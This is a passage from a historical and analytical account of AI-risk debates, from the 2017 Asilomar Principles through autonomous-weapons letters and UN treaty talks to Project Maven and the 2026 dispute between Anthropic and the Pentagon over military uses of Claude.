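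Very few of the fellows who replied to Etzioni expected superintelligence soon, which corrected an impression that many newspaper readers must have had. No machine had met Bostrom's full definition by March 2026, when the shortest of the four periods ended. Only six fellows chose the second period, which runs until 2041.

The exchange ended politely. Etzioni apologised to Bostrom for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared him to Donald Trump. In his response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

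Etzioni had also been a member of the 2009 panel, whose members were now on several sides of the dispute. Eight of the 25, including Etzioni, were early signers of the Puerto Rico letter. Nine helped write or oversee the Stanford report. Five did both, which was consistent because the letter called only for research and the report denied only that the threat was imminent. Selman had moved furthest from the panel's reassurance, and Ng was the most dismissive of the threat. Horvitz and Dietterich had stayed closest to the panel's 2009 view, but now put much less effort into reassuring people.

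### The Asilomar Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975 and the AAAI panel in 2009. Researchers funded by Musk's donation first spent two days discussing their projects. A larger group, which also included economists, lawyers and philosophers, then tried to agree on principles for the whole field.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference organisers and participants drew up the Asilomar AI Principles. The organisers read earlier reports on AI and condensed the opinions in them into a draft list of principles. They sent the list to participants before the meeting and revised it in response to their comments. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote individual principles and sometimes produced competing versions. Finally, the organisers polled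 all the participants on each version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

A 90 per cent threshold excludes anything a small minority strongly dislikes, so whatever passes is either widely believed or vague enough for people to read in different ways. It also measures agreement only among the people the institute invited.

The last five of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* deal with the long term. Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there is "no consensus". Four months earlier, the Stanford group had made such an assumption when it called superhuman robots probably impossible. Principle 20 adds that advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth and deserves proportionate planning.

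Under Principle 21, people should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to "their expected impact", which means the harm multiplied by its probability. This leaves the dispute unresolved because the principle doesn't specify the probability. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and another who puts it at one in a million can both accept the principle, but if they expect the same harm, the first will want 100,000 times as much effort as the second.

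Principle 22 covers AI systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. It requires "strict safety and control measures" but does not ban such systems, define the measures or name anyone to enforce them. Principle 23 states that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, not of one state or organisation. Despite the gaps in Principle 22, the two principles reflect much greater concern among researchers than the AAAI panel's reassurance of 2009.

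GeekWire remarked that these last two principles sounded as if they could inspire science-fiction plots. Even so, the California Legislature's *CA ACR96*, a resolution introduced in 2023, counted 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people as signatories of the principles.

Bill Hibbard, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, thought the principles needed a rule about openness. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, he argued that AI developers can interpret the principles in many ways because people disagree about what makes a society healthy and whose values should prevail. He thought that unless developers had to disclose what their systems were for and how they worked, the public could only trust "technology elites" to choose a reasonable interpretation, and that history gave people little reason for such trust.

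## The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons and the push for a treaty

At the IJCAI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, presented an open letter calling for a ban on some autonomous weapons. In 2013, Sharkey's committee had collected signatures from 272 experts in support of a ban. The new letter started with signatures from more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people (Tegmark, 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*). The signers included 14 current and former presidents of the field's societies. Stop Killer Robots (2015) later counted 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others.

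### What the signers wanted to ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example was an armed quadcopter drone that searches for and kills people who meet preset criteria. The definition excluded cruise missiles and drones whose pilots make all the targeting decisions. The signers thought AI had advanced enough that armies could feasibly deploy autonomous weapons within "years, not decades".

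The signers ended the letter by calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", not on all autonomous weapons. Navies could therefore keep the guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Armies could also keep offensive weapons that were under enough human control, but the signers didn't specify how much was enough. They didn't object to military AI in general, and wrote that it could make battlefields safer for civilians.

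The letter is 437 words long. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* called it "breezy" and closer to a Facebook post than a rallying cry.

### The danger of weapons that work

Sharkey had warned mainly that robots would kill the wrong people. The signers of the 2015 letter worried more about robots killing exactly the people their owners chose. They wrote that autonomous weapons would be ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and killing members of a particular ethnic group. Better machine perception would resolve much of Sharkey's objection but make this danger worse.

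In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Russell explained how he came to this view. Human Rights Watch had asked for his support in 2013, giving the example of a robot that mistakes children with toy guns for soldiers. He came to think that focusing on such accidents was a strategic mistake. He thought governments that distrusted one another's morals would not give up a weapon for moral reasons but might do so out of self-interest.

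An army that wants a million remotely piloted drones in the air at once needs something like a million operators, while autonomous weapons need none after launch. Autonomous weapons can also be tiny. Russell imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill someone at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them. They would not have to be very reliable. If each has an 80 per cent chance of success and an attacker sends three after every target, the chance that all three fail is 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or less than 1 per cent. This assumes that they fail for unrelated reasons, but a net that stops one might stop all three. Russell concluded that a small group could kill as many people as a weapon of mass destruction does, while choosing its victims by age, sex or religion and leaving buildings intact.

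Russell presented this case in Geneva in 2015 to member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted with it, but the Americans and British were not. He suspected that they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy that developed AI weapons.

Every government might prefer a world without autonomous weapons, but none wants to be the only one without them. The 2015 open letter predicted that this reasoning would lead to an arms race, which it called "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead. It warned that because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", first cheap enough for every significant army and then available to terrorists and warlords on the black market. A treaty could prevent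 this only if governments trusted one another to obey it. The letter did not explain how inspectors would check compliance, which would be difficult because a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software.

The most detailed criticism of the letter came from two AI researchers and a philosopher, Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”*. They found the two halves of the letter's arms-race argument hard to reconcile. If only major powers can afford to develop these weapons, they reasoned, the weapons will not soon be cheap enough for everyone, just as only a few countries have nuclear weapons. But the Kalashnikov, the letter's own comparison, is a counterexample. The Soviet Union developed it for its own army, and it then spread around the world because it was easy to copy.

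Another critic accepted the comparison but drew a different lesson. The University of Oxford's *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* asks whether the Americans of the late 1940s should have refused to develop their own rifle, the M16, knowing that simple and effective rifles were coming. If autonomous weapons will reach the wrong hands within 20 years, a responsible government needs to prepare for them. This is a good argument for research on defences but a weaker one for building the weapons, since a country's own swarm may not protect it from someone else's.

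### The comparison with chemists and biologists

The signers wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons and don't want others to "tarnish their field" by doing so. They feared a public backlash that would deprive people of AI's benefits. They compared AI researchers to chemists and biologists, most of whom also have no interest in building weapons, and who had broadly supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

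Ganascia and colleagues objected that German and French chemists had developed poison gas during the First World War, and that the ban came from public horror at its use, not from scientists. They added that many great physicists had worked on nuclear weapons. The critics were right that scientists have often built terrible weapons willingly. But the signers' claim was about what chemists and biologists want now, and biologists have a better record than the critics allowed. Russell recalls in his article that American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson in 1966, warning that biological weapons would become a cheap means of mass extermination. President Nixon gave up the weapons in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would reduce American security. Russell hoped the same reasoning would persuade governments again.

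Another weakness of the comparison is that civilian and military work are harder to separate in AI than in chemistry. Making nerve gas is quite different from making medicines, even if the two share some equipment. But software that lets a delivery drone find a front door could also help a weapon find a person, so an AI researcher can contribute to autonomous weapons without deciding to.

### Ackerman's case against a ban

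Evan Ackerman of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published the best-known reply to the letter within days. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* and Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quote it at length. Russell, Max Tegmark and Walsh answered him in the same magazine, and Russell and Walsh returned to his arguments in later articles.

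Ackerman thought a ban could not work. Customers want deliveries, so companies want drones that fly further, carry more and need less supervision. He argued that nobody would stop this research and that anyone could arm the result. In *Why we should ban killer robots* (2015), Walsh agreed that people can't uninvent the technology, but pointed out that they had not uninvented lasers either. Since the UN protocol against blinding lasers took effect in 1998, he wrote, no arms company had sold one and no army had used one in Syria or any other war. He added that even a partly effective ban is worth having, because states had destroyed 40 million landmines under the 1997 treaty.

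Blinding lasers are an easy case for Walsh, because armies had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy and gave up little. Landmines are a harder case. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, which suggests that a ban may not survive when a country fears invasion. Ackerman's argument is strongest against the hope of stopping everyone from building armed drones at home. It is weaker against mass production, which requires factories and suppliers that governments can regulate.

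Ackerman also thought that better robots could save lives. Soldiers follow rules of engagement, which tell them when they may shoot, and he believed sensors could check many of the conditions, such as whether a person has a weapon, is pointing it at you, or has fired it. Comparing armed robots to self-driving cars, he argued that people should use a self-driving car if it is even 5 per cent more likely than a human driver to keep its passengers safe, and that they may have a duty to develop armed robots if these might reduce casualties. Arkin still held a similar view that August, according to Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015), although he was not averse to a ban.

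Walsh replied that researchers would need decades to learn how to build an ethical robot, and that someone could hack it anyway. He also cited leaked documents suggesting that nearly nine out of ten people killed in American drone strikes were not the intended targets, and he expected worse results without a human in the loop. But the figure came from a few months of one campaign in Afghanistan, and humans controlled those strikes, so Ackerman could have used it as evidence that people choose targets badly.

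Russell gave a better answer. He said arguments like Ackerman's assume that armies will use autonomous weapons as they now use drones. Suppose a robot kills half as many civilians per attack as a piloted drone, but is so cheap and safe for its owner that armies attack three times as often. Civilian deaths would still rise by half. The Vice article added that careful robots help only if the people who program and command them want to spare civilians, and that an AI able to recognise civilians could advise human soldiers instead of replacing them.

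Ackerman ended by arguing that people should blame those who misuse a technology, not the technology itself. Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology, told Gizmodo that a technology can't always be separated from its misuse, since a nuclear weapon has no morally defensible use. He was unsure whether the same was true of killer robots. He sympathised with the ban but, like Ackerman, found it hard to imagine how one could work.

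In much of this exchange, the two sides were making different comparisons. Ackerman compared a robot with a soldier in the same battle. Walsh and Russell compared a world in which everyone has autonomous weapons with one in which few people do. Walsh complained in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, published in The Conversation, that another critic had never described the "endpoint" he expected an arms race to reach. Someone who believes that a ban will fail can answer that a world in which few people have these weapons is not achievable.

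### What counts as autonomous

The other critic, Jai Galliott, was a researcher on military robots who had once supported Sharkey's committee. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Galliott (2015) argued that no robot can kill without human intervention, because people program it and a commander decides to use it. He pointed out that the Australian Navy already had guns that detect, track and destroy incoming missiles by themselves, and that nobody objected to them.

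Some of this confusion came from the letter's wording. Ganascia and colleagues traced its definition to a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which describes a weapon that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without "further" intervention by an operator. The signers left out the quoted words. With them, Galliott's first objection fails, because the definition already allows for a person who builds the weapon and switches it on. The weapon is autonomous if nobody chooses the particular target afterwards. Russell compared this to a chess program. People write it and start it, but it soon reaches positions nobody has seen before and picks the moves itself.

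Ganascia and colleagues described the change similarly. A soldier has always aimed at a particular person or thing, but the owner of an autonomous weapon writes a description and the machine finds whatever fits it. They thought this was feasible for large objects such as radars and tanks, but not for people in a complicated setting. If humans can't tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, they argued, nobody can assemble the examples needed to teach a machine the difference. They preferred to ask which of a weapon's functions to automate, and how far, rather than whether the whole weapon is autonomous.

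Walsh answered Galliott's point about naval guns by saying that the signers wanted to ban only offensive weapons. But he counted the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun on South Korea's border with the North, among the weapons to ban. He said that in automatic mode it could find and kill people up to four kilometres away. A gun that guards a border is defensive in the ordinary sense. Its main difference from the naval gun is that it shoots at people instead of missiles. Russell later made this distinction, as did the Red Cross and the campaigners, who now want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

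Galliott also suspected that the signers were really afraid of robots with minds of their own. Walsh replied that they had not mentioned sentience and that stupid robots were bad enough. But at least one signer, George Dvorsky, who wrote the Gizmodo article, feared battles between AI systems more intelligent than people and too fast for people to follow.

### The founders' letter and *Slaughterbots*

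Walsh released a second letter on 21 August 2017, at the IJCAI conference in Melbourne. 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed it, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. In their press release, the organisers called it the first joint stance by AI and robotics companies. Until then only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada, had formally supported a ban.

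The same press release said the founders wanted the UN to ban the weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) asks governments to prevent an arms race and "find a way to protect us all", but does not contain the word "ban". The founders had timed the letter for the first meeting of a new group of government experts, which was due to begin that day, but the UN had cancelled the meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions.

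When the experts finally met in November, campaigners showed them *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell had made with a production company, using money from the Future of Life Institute. In the film, an arms manufacturer's chief executive shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones against members of Congress and university students. Russell wanted the film to replace the image of the Terminator, which he thought had taught people to regard autonomous weapons as science fiction. He was pleased when newspapers began to illustrate articles with stills from *Slaughterbots*.

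Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the work on the Pentagon's 2012 directive, was unimpressed. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) gives his verdict that the film, which already had more than two million views, worked well as propaganda and failed "miserably" as an argument. He accepted that the technology existed. But Mind Matters (2018) lists four further assumptions that he found doubtful or "completely fanciful":

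- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody will have an effective defence against them.
- Governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Russell answered the charge of science fiction by describing reactions to the film. Many of his AI colleagues had thought the chief executive's presentation was real, but the Russian ambassador angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell pointed out that a Turkish company had revealed an armed drone, the Kargu, earlier that year.

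The Kargu is evidence for Russell's position against the ambassador's, but it doesn't settle his dispute with Scharre. Scharre had conceded that the technology existed, and the two disagreed about what governments and terrorists would do with it. Scharre's argument about defences has weakened in one respect, because jamming the radio link to a pilot doesn't stop a drone that has no pilot. His doubts about mass production have held up better, as no government is known to have built millions of the tiny killer drones shown in the film.

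### The KAIST boycott and the 2018 pledge

In February 2018 the South Korean university KAIST opened a research centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The Korea Times reported that KAIST was joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. Walsh asked KAIST's president for assurances and, when none came, organised a boycott. Conn (2018) reports in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* that more than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed, including Russell, Sharkey, Selman, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They pledged not to visit KAIST, host its staff or work on its projects until the president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

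The researchers announced their boycott of KAIST on 4 April. The university's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied that KAIST had no intention of developing autonomous weapons and would not do research that violated human dignity. The researchers, by then 56, ended the boycott on 9 April.

No other action in this campaign got such a quick result. The boycott had the same strengths as the biologists' letter of 1974, because its prominent signers were giving something up to get something specific. They had also picked a target that, unlike an army or an arms company, depended on their goodwill. They won a promise, but KAIST kept the centre and its partner, and nobody outside could check the work. Shin may also have been telling the truth when he said the university had never planned to build killer robots.

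In July 2018, at the IJCAI conference in Stockholm, researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), promising not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or support anyone who does. Future of Life Institute (2018) counted more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries at the launch, including Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. More than 5,000 had signed by 2026.

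The 2015 signers asked governments to act, but the signers of the 2018 pledge also committed themselves not to help make autonomous weapons. They argued that machines should not take lives when there may be nobody to blame, and that the weapons would destabilise every country. But the pledge has no monitoring or penalties, and most signers worked at universities or companies that had no plans to make weapons. The pledge is difficult to keep only when an employer or a customer asks for military work, as happened at Google and Anthropic.

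### Eleven years of talks

Walsh said in 2017 that the 2015 letter had helped push autonomous weapons up the UN's agenda and begin formal talks. His claim fits the timing, since 123 states agreed to formal talks in December 2016. But those states had been discussing the subject informally since 2014, after pressure from Human Rights Watch and others, so the letter may only have strengthened a process already under way.

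Government support for a treaty grew. In August 2017, 19 states wanted an outright ban. By the end of 2021, according to Human Rights Watch, 40 wanted new law to ban or restrict the weapons, although China wanted to ban only their use, which would leave countries free to develop them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members.

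The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal even if a majority supports it. Russia, the United States, India and Israel did so at the treaty's review conference in December 2021. The members agreed only to "elaborate" possible measures over ten days of meetings the following year. Frustrated governments turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution but cannot make it binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) reports that the Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold its own meetings on the subject. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

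Opponents of a treaty argue that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Like Arkin, American and British diplomats have also argued that automatic target identification can make attacks more accurate and protect civilians. Russell and some other supporters of a ban sought a compromise with several opponents at Tegmark's house in late 2019, where they discussed banning only weapons below a certain size and explosive charge. States had similarly outlawed exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams in 1868. Such a limit would rule out swarms of tiny drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. It would suit people who had signed the 2015 letter because they feared cheap mass killing, but anyone who agreed with Asaro that a machine must never decide to kill would have to reject it.

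In September 2026 the government experts finished three years of work on the contents of a possible agreement. Their report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia and the United States insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions ethics or whether people can predict and explain what a weapon does.

The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. The United States proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines, according to KCLU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). A majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how that majority gave way during the last night. The "protocol"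 became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions" and "restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all three words, and by half past three "prohibitions" and "restrictions" had been removed and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate".

States therefore have two more years to develop an instrument whose legal force is undecided. The experts will recommend whether it should be binding, and any member can still block that. This is more than the 2021 conference achieved, because members have now agreed to produce a specific document by a set date. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told Anews that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban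 autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest.

Campaigners were harsher, with Stop Killer Robots complaining of a "watered-down mandate". *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Tegmark as saying that states had decided it was enough to talk for a fourteenth year "while these weapons enable atrocities".

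Supporters of a treaty could now leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as supporters of a landmine ban did. Russia and the United States would probably stay out. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but did reduce its stockpiles, so a treaty can influence countries that reject it. Such influence is much less certain for weapons that those countries consider decisive.

### Was "years, not decades" right?

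Taken literally, the forecast came too late, because naval guns and the Israeli Harpy, which dives into enemy radars, already selected and attacked targets by themselves in 2015. A better test of the forecast is the signers' own example, a small drone that hunts for people.

Experts disagreed widely about how soon autonomous weapons would arrive. Russell recalls that arms-control campaigners expected them in 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". In 2018 Ganascia and colleagues thought that the difficulty of describing targets and situations mathematically might delay them indefinitely.

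The best-known early case is from Libya in 2020. A 2021 UN report said Kargu-2 drones and other weapons had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters. Russell treats this as an autonomous attack, but "remotely" could describe a piloted drone, and the report did not establish that a Kargu had chosen a target by itself. The Kargu-2 is the size of a dinner plate and carries about three pounds of explosive, some 450 times as much as the drone Russell had imagined.

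By November 2026 the evidence was stronger but still mixed. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported activists' claims that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few instances. KCLU reported that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, and that some experts thought fully autonomous ones were months away. Many drones fall between remote control and full autonomy. For example, a pilot picks out a vehicle, and the drone steers itself for the last stretch in case the enemy jams its radio. Because a person chose the target, the drone doesn't meet the signers' definition, but it might after a software update.

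The signers were therefore closer than their critics about when autonomous weapons would be feasible, the only prediction they had dated. The weapons have not yet become the new Kalashnikovs. Cheap drones have spread to armies and militias around the world, but most still have pilots. Outsiders often can't tell which ones do, because public information doesn't always establish how far a person was involved in a particular attack (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

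## Researchers and military contracts, from Project Maven to the Anthropic dispute

In June 2018, a month before researchers signed the pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, Google's employees pressured the company into giving up its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. In 2026 the US government blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to allow two military uses of its models, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI sided with Anthropic.

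### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. People labelled vehicles, buildings and other objects in old footage to train a neural network, which then picked out similar objects in new footage. Google supplied some of the tools and said the software only flagged images for human review and was not for offensive use. But an officer may decide to attack a vehicle that the software has flagged. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) describes the analysis as part of the Pentagon's "targeting workflows".

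Google employees objected to Maven even though it left the decision to attack with people and so was not an autonomous weapon. In a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, they wrote that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Roughly 4,000 employees signed the letter, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. About a dozen employees resigned.

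Noel Sharkey's committee published a supporting letter from academics in May 2018. Peter Asaro and two other scholars wrote it, and more than 1,000 people signed. They argued that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to drop the human review, and that this made Maven a step towards autonomous weapons. They wanted Google to end the contract, keep people's personal data out of military projects and support a ban on autonomous weapons.

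On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

### The case against the protest

Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy defence secretary, thought the employees were considering only the deaths the software might cause, not those it might prevent. He said it might one day contribute to killing someone, but it might also save 500 Americans or 500 innocent civilians from an attack. He and General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also found it hard to understand why American technology companies would do business in China but not help their own country's armed forces.

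Some technology executives agreed with them. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued that a company that withdraws from military work gives up its influence over how armies use new technology. He offered to let Microsoft employees who objected move to other projects.

Work's argument is good if better video analysis mainly prevents mistakes. Google's engineers couldn't check whether it did, because they didn't see how officers used the results. The software could also let the military watch and attack more people, as Stuart Russell argued about autonomous weapons.

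The critics were right that Google's withdrawal would not stop Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work. Its Maven Smart System is now the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. This counts against the protest if its purpose was to keep AI out of drone warfare, but it matters less to an engineer who thought the work was wrong and did not want to do it.

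### Google's AI principles

Pichai published AI principles on 7 June 2018, promising that Google would not develop AI for weapons, for other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The employees had asked for more, and Google would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It isn't clear that the principles ruled out Maven, since the main purpose of software that labels video is not to injure people.

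Google returned to large military contracts before it changed this text, winning a share of a $9 billion Pentagon contract for cloud computing in December 2022. In February 2025 it removed the passage about weapons and surveillance, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and his colleague James Manyika announced the change, writing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security.

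Work and Dunford had used much the same argument against the protesters in 2018. The argument supports Google helping a democratic country's army, but not necessarily with weapons. Hassabis could drop Google's broader promise without breaking his own 2018 pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

By 2025 the Pentagon wanted general-purpose language models as well as software for single tasks like Maven's. In July it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

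The government was already running Anthropic's model, Claude, on its classified networks. When the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, the company refused to give up two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), issued the day before the Pentagon's deadline of 27 February. He was far friendlier to the military than the Maven protesters had been, and was proud that the armed forces used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyber operations.

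The first restriction was on mass surveillance within the United States. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but Amodei argued that powerful AI can automatically combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, for a whole population. He thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten post by anonymous lawyers and other readers, described another gap in the law. An agency that taps an undersea cable to find terrorists may "incidentally" collect messages from millions of Americans, keep them, and later search them for a particular person.

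The second restriction was on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. But he objected that current AI models are "simply not reliable enough" and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

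This is close to the temporary moratorium that Ronald Arkin backed in 2013, and very different from the permanent ban that Asaro wanted. If Anthropic's models become reliable enough and the Pentagon provides proper oversight, Amodei's stated reasons for refusing will no longer apply. Better models won't weaken his objection to surveillance, because they would make surveillance more effective.

### The Pentagon's case and the designation

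Pentagon officials held that the law determines what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add further rules. They told OpenAI that they considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended a similar principle after he and Amodei began to criticise each other in public. He said it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power (Fortune, 2026).

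Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it was free to choose another supplier. But Anthropic trains Claude to turn down some requests, so it can influence how a customer uses its product long after the sale, in a way that a company selling trucks to the army can't. The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse during an operation and that people would die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's evidence in court, which was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The second example is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

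Mondaq's *The Orwell Card* (2026) notes, however, that the restrictions had applied to the government's version of Claude since March 2025. During that period the Pentagon praised Anthropic and gave it a top-secret security clearance and the $200 million contract.

The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to remove the restrictions. It also threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said no American company had ever received. He said the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that Anthropic was a danger to it.

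On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and told military contractors to stop all business with the company. The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude in Pentagon work, and announced that Anthropic would sue.

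### "We Will Not Be Divided"

As the deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They believed the Pentagon was trying to get their companies to accept what Anthropic had refused. They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

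Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signers on 27 February. Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reported 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI a day later, and Fortune put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March. The organisers checked that signers were current employees but let them stay anonymous in public. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff sent a separate letter asking the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same two limits. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

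Google employs well over 100,000 people, so its signers were a very small part of the workforce, though most of their colleagues don't work on AI. The signers asked for much less than the Maven protesters had. Someone willing to help the army plan operations could still sign, as long as they wanted a person to decide whom to kill. This made it easier for employees of rival companies to agree, and it matched the position Anthropic was already defending.

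### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company claimed to have stronger safeguards than Anthropic had negotiated and said it opposed the designation.

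OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack. Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes a legal group's conclusion that nothing in the weapons clause constrains the Pentagon. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the contract's limits by changing its policy later. Astral Codex Ten doubted that a court would read it that way.

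OpenAI's technical safeguards looked stronger than its contract wording. The Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, so it can't install them on a drone. OpenAI runs the filters that block forbidden requests, and its engineers have security clearances to monitor the work. These measures make it hard to build a drone that uses OpenAI's model to find targets on its own after losing its radio link. They would not physically stop a model in a data centre from picking targets and sending the coordinates to a weapon, so OpenAI would have to notice and block that. But the Pentagon wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates", Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

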